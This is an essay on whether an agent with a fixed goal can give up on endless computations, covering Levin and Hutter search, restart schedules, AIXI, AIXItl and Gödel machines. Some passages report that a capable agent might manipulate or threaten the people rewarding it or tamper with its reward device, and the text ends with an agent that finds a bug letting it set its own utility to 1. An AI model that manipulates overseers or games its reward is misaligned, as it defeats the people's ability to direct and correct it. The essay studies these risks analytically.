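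Hutter's algorithm instead proves in advance that a program is correct, so the program's outputs need no checking. The user supplies a specification, which can be a slow program that gives the right answers. The algorithm then runs three processes side by side.

The first process gets 10 per cent of the time and goes through all possible proofs in order. Whenever a proof establishes that a program always gives the same answers as the specification, and that its running time never exceeds a certain formula, the process adds the program and the formula to a list. The second process, also with 10 per cent, uses each formula on the list to compute a time limit for the problem at hand, and keeps track of the program with the lowest limit. It divides its time as Levin's search does, so that a program and formula with a combined length of m bits get a share of 2^-m. The third process has the other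 80 per cent. It runs the program that currently has the lowest limit for 1 step, then starts again with whichever program has the lowest limit by then for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and so on until one finishes. The third process then prints the answer and shuts down the other two.

For any program that the first process could eventually find, the total time is at most

5 × T + d × (the time needed to compute T) + c,

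where T is the proved limit on that program's running time for the given input, and c and d are constants that depend on the program but not on the input. The 5 comes from the third process. Because its attempts double in length, the first one that is long enough takes fewer than 2T steps, and all the attempts together take fewer than 4T. Since the process has 80 per cent of the time, this comes to at most 4T / 0.8 = 5T.

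If there is a way to multiply matrices in about n^2 log n operations, and a proof that it works, Hutter's algorithm already runs at most about five times slower than that on large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered the method. Levin's huge multiplier is gone, but the constants are now equally huge. The constant c covers the time needed to find the right proof, and it doubles with every bit of the proof's length. For a proof of L bits, c is 40 × 2^(L+1) times a further factor for checking proofs. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, which is only a few lines of text, the power of two alone has 302 digits. An agent would have to do this search only once, since it can save the state of the search and continue from there on the next problem, but even one search would take far too long.

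Endless computations are a normal part of this algorithm. The search through proofs never ends by itself, and some of the calculations in the second process may not end either. Together, these two processes never take more than a fifth of the time. The objective is part of the specification, and a program is added to the list only if it provably matches that specification.

The algorithm relies on proof, so it ignores any program that works but has no proof. This is unavoidable, because Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and faster ones. "Well-defined" is also a demanding condition. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) takes it to mean that solutions can be formally proved correct and that time limits are provably quick to compute. Hutter says his theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems,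 and most of what people want from an intelligent agent is poorly specified.

Hutter's argument shows that the algorithm always agrees with the specification, but the proof system that the algorithm uses can't prove this, a point Hutter credits to Peter van Emde Boas. If it could, the system could also prove itself free of contradictions, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Anyone who trusts the algorithm therefore relies on reasoning from outside that system.

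### Reusing earlier solutions

Levin's and Hutter's methods start from scratch on each new kind of problem. Schmidhuber designed the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) to carry what it learns from one problem to the next. It permanently stores each program that solves a task. On the next task, it spends half of its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on fresh programs, which can call or copy anything in storage. The right program may be very short if it can use old solutions, and trying useless ones slows the search by only a small factor. Schmidhuber calculates that OOPS takes at most about eight times as long as an ideal searcher with the same initial preferences among programs, because splitting the time in half, doubling the time limits, and cleaning up the memory after each trial each add a factor of two.

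Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 30 disks, the shortest solution has more than a billion moves. OOPS first learned a simpler task, writing a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which took about a third of a day on an ordinary PC. Within a few more days, it found a single program that solved the puzzle for every number of disks up to 30. Reusing the earlier solution made the search about a thousand times faster.

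The programs that OOPS tries can even change the odds of the search picking each of their next instructions, so part of the search method can change while the tests for success stay the same. Much of the credit belongs to Schmidhuber, though, who chose the basic instructions and picked a first task that resembled the second. OOPS doesn't invent helpful practice tasks, and a bad sequence of tasks can waste more time than it saves. The guarantee also depends on undoing the effects of every trial, which is easy in a simulation but may be impossible with a physical robot.

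### Learned guesses

Language models offer a much richer source of experience than a list of past solutions. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, apply this to Levin's search. Learning can make the search faster but not more accurate, since with a reliable checker the search eventually finds a correct answer anyway. If certain pieces of code recur in good solutions, giving them short names shortens every program that uses them. Each bit saved halves the search time. If experience reduced the 100-bit program above to 40 bits, the search would take about 18 millionths of a second instead of 640,000 years.

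Achille and Soatto replace program length with the probability that a trained model gives to a line of reasoning. A solution to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits long. They prove that the speed-up from training is exactly 2 to the power of the number of bits of information that the training data contain about the solution. The same applies to a prompt, so a hint that supplies 10 useful bits makes the search about a thousand times faster. But if a simple process generated both the old problems and the new ones, the data can't contain more information than it takes to describe that process, and beyond that limit further training doesn't help. Human writing seems rich enough that this limit is far off.

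These theorems describe the best that learning could achieve. Evidence that learned guesses help in practice comes from *Levin tree search*, a version of Levin's method for searching trees of possible moves. A trained model gives each move a probability, and at each step the search explores the position with the lowest ratio of depth to probability. The number of positions it explores is at most the solution's own ratio. If a solution takes ten moves, each chosen from two options, it is one of 1,024 paths, but if the model gives each correct move a probability of 0.9, the search needs at most 10 / 0.9^10, or about 29 positions.

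*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018), which introduced the method, tested it with a neural network on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The method solved most of the levels and explored many fewer positions than one of the best conventional planners. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) trained its model directly to lower the guaranteed limit. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving with Bounded Language Model* (2026) applied the method to language models, treating each intermediate thought as a position in the tree and taking the probabilities from the model. In all of this work, the guarantee depends on how good the model's probabilities are. If a model gives the right move a probability close to zero, the limit is as useless as the one for blind search.

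Achille and Soatto also describe a small version of Clark's trap inside a language model. Suppose a model usually reaches an answer in 100 steps, but one time in a hundred it starts a chain of reasoning that never ends. Someone who runs each attempt to completion will eventually meet an endless one, so the average time to an answer is infinite. A search that divides its time among several attempts needs at most about 200 steps, and cutting attempts off and restarting them on a suitable schedule does nearly as well. Achille and Soatto conclude that a language model alone is not an efficient problem solver, and that an agent needs a search procedure around the model to decide how long each chain of reasoning may run.

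## The reply that giving up need not change the goal

Interleaving stops an endless computation from blocking other work, but it still takes a share of the agent's time for as long as the agent exists. The agent would often do better to drop the computation. Clark's argument implies that a mind with a fixed goal can't do so if the goal itself commits it to the pursuit. The reply is that dropping a line of work is usually a choice of method, which an agent can make in order to serve the same goal.

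Powell argued to Clark in October 2009 that a mind can give up on an approach without changing its goal. Powell had suggested that a mind could watch for a lack of progress using a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the main work. Clark preferred boredom. Powell answered that the two are formally the same, "just methods of noticing that progress isn't being made" and then trying something else. Neither has to change the goal, and a changeable goal doesn't make a mind immune to the halting problem. In Powell's view, a mind stuck in a pointless loop would be "a moron" rather than a mind with a fixed goal.

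The two do the same job, but a thread has one practical advantage. If a program starts a computation and waits for it to finish, nothing else in the program runs in the meantime, including any boredom mechanism. A thread with its own share of processor time keeps running, so Powell's reply depends on interleaving. The monitor's own checks also have to end. It can check whether the search has produced anything useful in the last million steps, but a check on whether the search will ever produce anything might never finish.

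### Machines with limited memory

Powell also reported a proof that a monitor can, in principle, detect every endless run on a real computer, because real computers have limited memory. Suppose a machine takes no outside input and its present state (including everything in memory) completely determines the next one. If there are N possible states, a run that lasts more than N steps must repeat a state and so loop forever. The monitor can therefore determine whether the program halts by watching it for N + 1 steps.

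Dan Fabulich had raised limited memory as an objection to the Goldbach machine in December 2000. He told Clark that a machine with a finite tape eventually runs out of room for the next number. It then either halts or wraps around to a small number, like an old mileage counter, and one can predict which. Clark replied that a Turing machine has as much tape as it needs, and that anyone who knew whether this one halts would have settled the conjecture. Knowing this would settle the conjecture only if the tape is unlimited. The next day Fabulich pointed out that a computer with 512 megabytes of memory can't hold a number greater than 2^4,294,967,296. A computer with 1,024 megabytes could determine whether the smaller one halts, but the answer would leave the conjecture open for all larger numbers. Fabulich conceded that predicting the 1,024-megabyte computer would require a still bigger one,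 and so on without end.

A computer with about twice the program's memory can detect whether the program is looping. It runs two copies, one twice as fast as the other. If the program is looping, the two copies will eventually be in exactly the same state, so the monitor doesn't need to keep a list of past states. A mind could use this method to check any part of itself that uses up to slightly less than half its memory, but it could never check all of itself this way.

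The obstacle is time. Powell's post gives the number of possible memory contents as the square of the number of bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so the correct number is 2 raised to the number of bits. For a kilobyte, which has 8,192 bits, the square is about 67 million, but 2^8192 is about 10^2466. A computer going through 10^18 states a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

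Clark thought the method was of no practical use, a view also stated in the paper that gives the proof. Powell disagreed, arguing that programmers can split a program into small components. They would keep input, output and randomness apart from the rest, test the lowest-level components directly, then test the parts that connect them, using simple stand-ins for the components already tested. Powell estimated that a component using a few mebibytes of memory would have "terabytes or less of possible states", which would fit on a disk.

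That estimate seems to come from the mistaken formula. One mebibyte is 8,388,608 bits, and the square of that is about 7 × 10^13. A table with one bit for each of that many states would fill about 9 terabytes. The correct number of states has more than 2.5 million digits. *Halting problem*, a worked example for programmers, shows how small a component has to be for such a table to be practical, using a basic processor with only 40 bits of storage. Even this processor has about 10^12 possible states, so a table with one bit for each takes 137 gigabytes, and every further bit of storage doubles its size.

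Powell's plan is more promising if the checker reasons about the code instead of listing states. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested leading language models on programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, a competition for software that verifies other software. The models were often very good at predicting whether a program would end, but when a program could run forever, they frequently failed to describe the endless path in a form that a checking tool could confirm. A mind would need proofs that can be checked this way to certify all of its own code, as Powell proposed, although good predictions are enough for a monitor that only decides where to spend time.

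In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) recommends defining AI systems with finite sets only, which he considers adequate for a finite universe and which avoid the mathematical problems of infinite sets. This would remove Turing's theorem from Clark's argument, but most of the worry would remain. A search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, run on an ordinary computer, would not repeat a state before the stars burn out, so the monitor would still have to decide when to give up without waiting for proof.

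### When to start again

Computer scientists have worked out rules for giving up on programs that make random choices. A Las Vegas algorithm always gives a correct answer if it finishes, but its running time depends on its random choices. Suppose one finishes in 10 steps half of the time and otherwise never finishes. Its average running time is infinite. If the user stops every attempt after 10 steps and starts again with new random choices, each attempt takes 10 steps and has an even chance of success, so the user needs two attempts on average, or 20 steps. The user still wants the same answer after abandoning an attempt.

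For any cut-off, the average total time is the average length of an attempt, including attempts that the cut-off ends, divided by the chance that an attempt finishes in time. With a cut-off of 100 steps, the average attempt in this example lasts 55 steps and the average total is 110. With a cut-off of 9, no attempt ever succeeds. Usually nobody knows the right cut-off in advance, so any choice risks wasting time if it is too high or never succeeding if it is too low.

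In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman found a sequence of cut-offs that works without this knowledge:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

To extend the sequence, one writes out everything so far a second time and then adds the next power of two. Scaman (2023), in *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities*, states the guarantee. If the best possible rule for an algorithm takes ℓ steps on average, this sequence takes at most

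192 × ℓ × (log ℓ + 5)

steps on average, where the logarithm is to base 2. In the example, ℓ is 20 and the guarantee is about 36,000 steps. The actual average is between 137 and 138. The first cut-off long enough to succeed is 16, which comes after 64 wasted steps. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also proved that the logarithm is unavoidable in a guarantee of this kind, since for every fixed sequence there are algorithms on which it averages at least ℓ × log ℓ / 8 steps.

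Restarting can also do harm. If an algorithm always takes exactly 1,024 steps, the sequence spends 10,240 steps on attempts that are too short before it allows one to finish. *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023) counts this as a serious drawback, because using the sequence isn't guaranteed to do at least as well as letting the process run.

Scaman improves on this by interleaving the rules for giving up. One rule makes each cut-off a third longer than the last, and its average total time is at most eight times the algorithm's median running time. Other rules lengthen their cut-offs more slowly, which suits algorithms that rarely finish quickly. Each rule gets a fixed share of the time, so the combination's average time is at most the limit for any one rule divided by that rule's share. If an algorithm always takes the same time, the combination takes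 at most 23 times as long, whatever that time is. An agent therefore doesn't need to know how soon to give up, because it can interleave several rules.

These rules are in everyday use. Scaman mentions solvers for logic problems and searches of large graphs, and *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) applies them to programs that plan a robot's movements by random sampling. The rules help only if a new attempt can go differently from the last. A plain Goldbach search that restarted would test 4, 6 and 8 again, so an agent that gives up on one should save its place and try another method.

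### The cost of thinking

Restart rules shorten the wait for an answer, but they don't determine when an agent should stop looking for one. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) treats when to stop as a decision like any other. An agent choosing among several options can first run simulations to learn how good they are. Its objective is the expected worth of its final choice minus c for each simulation it runs.

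*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the rule that follows from this. A computation's value is how much it is expected to improve the decision if the agent continues optimally, minus the penalty for that computation and any that follow. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and acts. The agent uses one standard to decide what to compute, when to stop and what to do, so stopping requires no change of objective.

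Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy performs, on average, at most

(the value of perfect information) / c

computations. If knowing everything about the options would be worth 5 units and each computation costs 0.01, the average is at most 500.

A single decision can take longer, and there may be no fixed limit. In one example, the first option succeeds half of the time, while the second succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent considers both rates equally likely. If the penalty for simulating is suitably small, the best policy is to simulate the second option until its successes and failures differ by two. Starting from a tie, the chance that two more simulations produce another tie is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 4/9 (the paper's figure of 1/3 appears to be a slip). The chance that the agent is still undecided after 20 simulations is therefore about 1 in 3,300.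 The agent could in theory keep simulating forever, but the probability is zero.

A rule that looks only one computation ahead is simpler to follow, but it tends to stop too early because changing a decision often takes several computations. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy continues whenever this rule does. Boredom may have the same fault if it responds mainly to whether the next step looks promising.

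An agent with limited time has a reason to quit a hopeless search, because it could use that time to pursue the same goal in a better way. If the agent that wants to settle Goldbach's conjecture spends a month testing even numbers, it can't spend that month looking for a proof. An agent with endless time and memory, and no reason to hurry, might never need to drop a search, since it could interleave all of them forever.

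Clark would probably answer that the agent can't estimate any of this, since he denied in 2000 that anyone could assign meaningful probabilities to the outcomes of a Goldbach search. Calude and Stay show in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* that some estimates are possible if one assumes a computable probability distribution over running times. Exact deadlines are uncomputable in general, but under that assumption one can compute a waiting time after which the chance that a program will still halt is as small as one likes.

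Clark could reject this result because it depends on the assumed distribution, but that would create a problem for his own remedy, boredom. A bored mind quits because it judges that more of the same is unlikely to help. If it can't make that judgement, its boredom is no better than a timer, which a mind with a fixed goal can also use.

### Whether boredom changes the goal

Clark and Powell agree that a mind should be able to give up, but they disagree about whether this involves changing its goal. To decide this in a particular case, it helps to ask whether the agent's old objective favoured dropping the work, given what the agent knew, and whether the agent would resume the work if its prospects improved.

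Suppose the Goldbach agent stops testing even numbers because a counterexample now looks unlikely. Then someone proves that if the conjecture fails anywhere, it fails below 10^20. Extending the existing checks to 25 times their present range would settle the question, so an agent that still wants it settled has a strong reason to resume testing. If the agent doesn't resume, even though it has nothing better to do, its goal has probably changed.

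Passing this test is good evidence that the goal hasn't changed. Failing it is weaker evidence that the goal has changed, because a crude timer might prevent the agent from ever returning to a search even if its standard of success stayed the same. The bored person in Clark's letter, who gives up on one train of thought for something more promising, passes at least the first half of the test. Clark doesn't mention whether the person would return to the old idea after a new discovery.

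The test is harder to apply if a mind values variety for its own sake. Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that humans do. Evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but they now want new experiences as ends in themselves. He warns against concluding that every rational agent would value variety in this way.

His example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. He expects it to spend some of its resources looking for better methods, and fewer as improvements become harder to find. It would use the best method it knew over and over without getting bored. This agent gives up on unpromising research, which is what Clark wanted from boredom, without ever changing its goal.

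A mind that does value variety might abandon the Goldbach search while it was going well. It would fail the test if judged by the conjecture alone, but quitting could serve its objective if that objective had always been to settle the conjecture and also have new experiences. A bored person may therefore be choosing a better method or acting on a wish for variety that was there all along, and neither is a clear example of dropping a top goal.

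Yudkowsky also considers what a mind should be allowed to get bored with. He exempts low-level processes such as breathing, and high-level ones such as changing one's beliefs in response to evidence or valuing sentient minds over paperclips. Novelty matters at the level between these, in the particular problems and activities a mind takes up. This closely matches the distinction between objectives and methods. For example, it may be useful for a scientist to get bored with one experiment, though getting bored with evidence would be a disaster.

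A mind that can redesign itself can also choose where boredom applies. *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), an earlier essay of his, suggests that such a mind could exempt its lowest-level operations, just as the visual cortex does not tire of processing what the eyes take in. But the same power could make boredom useless as a safeguard, because the mind could switch it off as easily as a monitoring thread. The essay mentions an example from the novel *Permutation City*, in which someone modifies themselves to enjoy a thousand years of carving table legs.

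### Quitting too soon, and having nowhere else to go

Clark is right that giving up has a price. Calude and Stay describe a small machine with eight possible 3-bit programs, six of which halt:

| Steps taken | Programs still running | Of these, how many will halt later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 15 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 0 |

Someone who gives up after 15 steps abandons a program that would have halted on step 16. On this machine, 16 steps is a perfect cut-off, but for longer programs any computable limit will sometimes be too short.

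This loss affects every mind that quits, whether or not its goals can change. A mind with a fixed goal can reduce the loss by giving up only temporarily. It can save its place and come back later, or use cut-offs that keep growing, as Levin's search does, though it can still run out of time before it finishes.

Clark has a better case when only one result counts. Suppose a mind's objective is worth 1 if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and 0 otherwise, and places no value on time. The mind gives up nothing of value by searching, so c is zero and the limit that Hay and colleagues give no longer applies. As long as the mind sees any chance of success, continuing is better than stopping. Even if its monitor detects no progress for a billion years, the only alternative that could be worth trying is another way of searching for the same exception.

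If someone then proved the conjecture, the mind would have no reason to prefer continuing or stopping. Hay and colleagues have their agents stop when there is a tie, but a mind that kept searching would be making no mistake by its own standard. It would need a new goal to have anything worth doing, so Clark is right about this mind. Even so, the ability to change its goal might not help, because its present goal gives it no reason to do so. Something outside that goal, such as an urge to quit that overrides it, would have to cause the change.

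*Objective morality* (Clark, November 1999) describes a goal of this kind. A designer builds an AI to find out whether objective morality exists and gives this question priority over everything else. If objective morality exists but nobody can prove it, the AI will search forever, and it may be unable to prove that the search is futile. Clark concluded that it would be unwise to hardwire an AI to keep working on any problem "until an answer is found".

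This is good advice about which goals to build in, but it doesn't show that a built-in goal must be changeable. The designer could instead tell the AI to spend at most a tenth of its time on the question, or to give some weight to other useful work. Either goal would let the AI leave the question unanswered and do something else worthwhile, even if nobody could change the goal.

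## General agents designed around a fixed objective

Clark claims that no intelligence could stay sane with an unalterable top goal, so a single counterexample would refute him. In the early 2000s Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed general agents that could in principle learn almost any task while pursuing one objective. They were not answering Clark, but their designs can serve as existence proofs that general competence and a fixed objective are compatible, even though the agents would need absurd amounts of computing power. If a design assumes the halting problem away, however, Clark could fairly reply that it isn't the kind of mind he was talking about.

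### AIXI

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent called AIXI that deals with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and then receives an input, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its objective is to collect as much reward as possible up to some horizon, such as the end of its life. AIXI doesn't know what its environment is like, so it considers every program that could be producing its inputs. In each cycle it looks for the policy p (a rule for choosing actions in response to inputs) with the highest value of

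Σ 2^-l(q) × V(p, q)

and takes the next action under that policy. The sum runs over every program q that would have produced all the inputs so far in response to AIXI's actions. The length of q in bits is l(q), and V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect from q between now and the horizon. The weight 2^-l also appears in Levin's search, but there it is a share of computing time and here it is a degree of belief.

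Suppose that only two programs fit AIXI's history so far. Program A is 10 bits long and program B is 13 bits long, so A has eight times the weight of B. Under both programs, pulling the left lever gives a reward of 1. Pulling the right lever gives a reward of 0 under A and 6 under B. If AIXI has one cycle left, the left lever scores 8 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 9 and the right lever scores 8 × 0 + 1 × 6 = 6, so it pulls the left one. If it has two cycles left, pulling the left lever twice scores 18. Trying the right lever and then using whichever lever is better scores 8 × (0 + 1) + 1 × (6 + 6) = 20, so AIXI tries the right lever first. If that gives no reward, program B no longer fits the history and drops out of the sum, and AIXI switches to the left lever.

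AIXI tries the right lever because this serves its objective, and abandons it for the same reason once the evidence changes. Its formula has no separate rule for exploring or giving up.

Hutter shows that no other agent gets at least as much average reward as AIXI in every environment and more in at least one. He expects AIXI to be optimal in stronger senses too, but shows that no agent is guaranteed to eventually do as well in every environment as one that knew the environment from the start.

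### Why nobody can compute AIXI

Evaluating AIXI's formula requires knowing which programs fit the history. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and no general test can identify them. Running all the programs in turns keeps improving an estimate of the formula's sum, but there is no way to tell when the estimate is good enough. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter therefore describes AIXI as more a definition than an algorithm.

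*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter, proves that AIXI is uncomputable whatever programming language one uses to measure program length. Suppose that some program could compute AIXI's actions. One could then build an environment that runs this program and gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do. If the agent ever deviates, the environment gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle. AIXI learns to predict what happens along its own path, so it comes to expect almost no reward from continuing. But the environment's own program always fits the history, so it keeps some weight in AIXI's sum over programs, and under that program deviating gives a reward of 1 forever. Eventually AIXI expects more reward from deviating, so it does something that AIXI would not do, which is a contradiction. The proof that no program can decide halting has the same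 form.

Settling for a nearly optimal agent may not make the agent computable. Leike and Hutter construct cases in which a nearly optimal version of AIXI solves problems at least as hard as the halting problem. When the agent's lifetime has no fixed end, the problems can be as hard as deciding whether a program will print digits forever.

AIXI is therefore a poor counterexample to Clark's argument, which is about minds that can't tell which of their searches will end. AIXI weighs every program correctly, as though it could tell, so a fair counterexample has to be computable.

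### AIXItl

Hutter's computable agent, AIXItl, chooses actions by comparing programs instead of calculating AIXI's sum. In each cycle, programs of at most l bits run for at most t steps each. Each program proposes an action and estimates how much reward it would collect from then on.

A useless program could win such a contest by giving itself an enormous rating. AIXItl therefore admits only programs that come with a proof that, after any possible history, the program's rating is no higher than the reward it would collect on average, using AIXI's weights for the possible environments. A program may underrate itself, but it will then tend to lose.

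The agent works as follows:

1. Before it starts to act, it goes through every possible proof of a chosen length and keeps the programs that some proof shows never to overrate themselves.
2. It discards any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. If a program has not produced an action and a rating by then, the agent interrupts it and gives it a rating of 0.
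4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest rating.
5. It receives the next input and goes back to step 3.

Step 3 deals with non-halting computations. If a program gets stuck, its rating is 0 and another program chooses the action, so every cycle ends after a limited number of steps. A rating of 0 can't be too high because Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative. If all rewards were negative, 0 would beat every rating that wasn't too high, and the agent would select a stuck program.

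Hutter says that running many programs with a time limit on each was already a well-known idea. His contribution was the rule for choosing between them. The rule is useful only if some good program can prove its rating, which is possible because AIXI's value can be approximated from below. A program can run this endless approximation for, say, a million steps, then stop and use the figure reached as its rating. That figure is never too high, and it approaches the true value as the number of steps grows.

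Hutter proves that AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits whose proof is short enough. The result compares proven ratings, not rewards actually received, so a program that chooses excellent actions can still lose because it can't justify them. Hutter doubts that a sufficiently complex program could find good actions without being able to justify them at all, though he accepts that the justification may be hard to turn into a rating. He also points out that a program may have to continue a plan that a different program began, like a chess player who takes over someone else's game halfway through.

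Each cycle takes about t × 2^l steps. If l is only 100 bits and each program gets one second, a single computer could need about 4 × 10^22 years for one cycle. The search for proofs before the first cycle takes even longer, because its running time doubles with every bit of proof length and the proofs are usually much longer than the programs they are about. Hutter had already given the figure of 2^l × t in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He wrote there that the ideal agent would take time t and be at least as intelligent as every other agent that takes time t, but that such an agent may not exist.

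An agent can exclude programs that never halt without using a time limit. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proposes agents that describe their environment in languages where every program halts, such as typed lambda calculi. These agents need no limit on program length, but no such language can express every program that halts.

AIXItl is a much better answer to Clark than AIXI. It is an ordinary program, though impractically slow, and it acts in every cycle even though it can't tell in general which computations will halt. It may follow a different program in each cycle, but it always chooses by the same standard. It has no way to drop that standard, and it doesn't need one to handle computations that never halt.

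### The Gödel machine

AIXItl can never change its own procedure. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes an agent that could rewrite any part of its software, including the part that decides on rewrites. The agent has two subroutines that share its computing time. One interacts with the environment, using any existing learning method, even a weak one. The other searches for proofs that a rewrite would be worthwhile.

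The proofs start from axioms stored in the machine's memory. These describe how the hardware works, what software the machine began with, what resources each computation uses, and what the designers know about the environment. They also define the objective, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. Other objectives, such as maximizing worst-case performance, are possible if they can be stated formally.

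The proof searcher applies a form of Levin's search to programs that write proofs, so a program that never halts can't hold up the others. Each of these programs can also propose a replacement for some or all of the machine's software. The machine makes the replacement only after it finds a proof of a statement of this form:

(expected utility of switching to the new software at time t) > (expected utility of keeping the present software)

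The time t lies slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If t has already passed when the check ends, the machine does not switch.

A machine that keeps its present software continues to search for better rewrites. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem uses this fact to show that, if the axioms are consistent, making the rewrite has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. The expected utility also accounts for later rewrites, so it would reflect the harm from a change that made the machine faster today but led it to ruin itself next year.

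The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It does not guarantee that an accepted rewrite is the best possible program, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Schmidhuber notes that for some objectives and environments the machine can never prove that any rewrite is an improvement. The axioms might also be consistent but wrong about the world, in which case a rewrite with a valid proof could be disastrous. Proofs about a successor that relies on the same axioms raise a further problem, the Löbian obstacle.

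Schmidhuber doesn't think anyone should worry about improvements that the machine can't prove, because he thinks humans couldn't do much about them either. This argument seems hasty, since programmers constantly make changes that they can't prove to be improvements, and test whether they help by trying them.

One of Schmidhuber's examples is a machine that has to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture as quickly as possible. Its reward is 1/t, where t is the time it takes to produce and verify a proof. The machine therefore has a reason to change its search method whenever it can prove that the switch is worthwhile. It is still rewarded only for settling the conjecture, so if neither a proof nor a disproof exists, it will earn nothing however often it rewrites itself.

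Schmidhuber allows the machine to replace its own utility function, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the present one. For instance, it might trim its objective to save storage, which is one of Bostrom's exceptions. Clark could cite this as a goal that can change, but the change must serve the present goal, whereas Clark wanted a mind that could abandon its top goal when it was making no progress towards it.

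A Gödel machine may give up much of its intelligence if doing so serves its objective. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible. There the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and only repeat that action.

### Plugging in an objective

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong defended Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, a draft he posted online in 2012. He argued that AIXI, AIXItl and Gödel machines work for "whatever utility function is plugged into them", and concluded that the thesis seems trivially true in the extreme theoretical case.

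A reader commented "False" on the draft, objecting that AIXI maximises a reward signal that arrives through its senses, not something in the world. AIXI's possible environments are arbitrary programs that share no feature one could label as a paperclip or a person, so a designer can't write an objective that counts paperclips directly in every program. The designer has to set up a device that sends a reward when it detects a paperclip, and AIXI will then maximise those rewards. The commenter added that AIXI's optimality assumes access to a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can determine whether any given program halts.

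Armstrong accepted the correction. The published version, *General Purpose Intelligence*, instead pairs each measurable goal with a reward signal and argues that the designs work for any such signal. A footnote sets aside the difficulties of measuring a goal. The paper also concludes more modestly that the thesis "seems true" in the extreme case, where the earlier version called it trivially true.

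This repair is enough to answer Clark, whose argument would apply equally to a mind that wanted reward and one that wanted paperclips. It is less helpful to anyone who wants a machine to pursue a particular goal in the world, because the agent could keep its objective and still tamper with the device that delivers its reward. Hutter recognised in 2003 that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. He thought that AIXI would probably resist interfering directly with its own reward signal, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because such interference was unlikely to help it survive in the long term.

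Armstrong excludes goals that would keep an agent from functioning, such as one that takes several planets' worth of material to write down or one that the agent needs twenty years to check. He also excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as being less efficient. But he allows impossible goals, which Clark gave as one reason a fixed goal is dangerous. Armstrong's example is disproving *modus ponens*, the rule that lets one infer B from A and "if A then B". An intelligent agent would quickly see that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, and could start working on that.

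Since AIXI is impossible to build and the computable designs are too slow to be practical, Armstrong adds a thought experiment. Suppose someone asks an agent like AIXI to design an agent that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If it succeeds, an efficient agent with that goal is physically possible. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must therefore claim that the AIXI-like agent would fail for some goal. Armstrong finds that claim extraordinary, but he doesn't prove that the agent would succeed.

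*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) lets the designer assign a utility to each whole history of actions and observations, with or without rewards. The objective is still about what the agent does and observes, so it does not fully answer the commenter. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) comes closer by defining the objective in terms of the agent's learned model of its environment.

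Wyeth and Hutter find that even some objectives about histories have no optimal policy. In their example, an agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the time step at which it presses. Pressing at step 2 gives a reward of 0.5, and at step 100, 0.99. The agent would always do better to wait one more step, but if it waits forever it gets nothing.

This trap closely resembles the one Clark described, but it does not involve the halting problem, because the agent can know everything about its situation and still have no best time to press. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events very late in a history can change its utility only very slightly.

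Only one of two versions of the Goldbach objective meets this condition. Schmidhuber's reward of 1/t is continuous, because success after a trillion steps is worth almost the same as no success. An objective worth 1 if the agent ever finds a counterexample and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because success is worth just as much however late it comes. Clark's case was strongest for this second kind of objective. The proof that a best policy exists covers only the first version.

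### Judging future selves by the present objective

An agent that can rewrite itself might replace its objective with one that is easier to achieve. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would want to do this. In the paper's model, every action affects the world and also selects the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time.

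One example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility at each step is a reward between 0 and 1, depending on whether its move was legal and who has won. The interface has a bug, and the agent discovers a command that would set its utility to 1 whatever happens.

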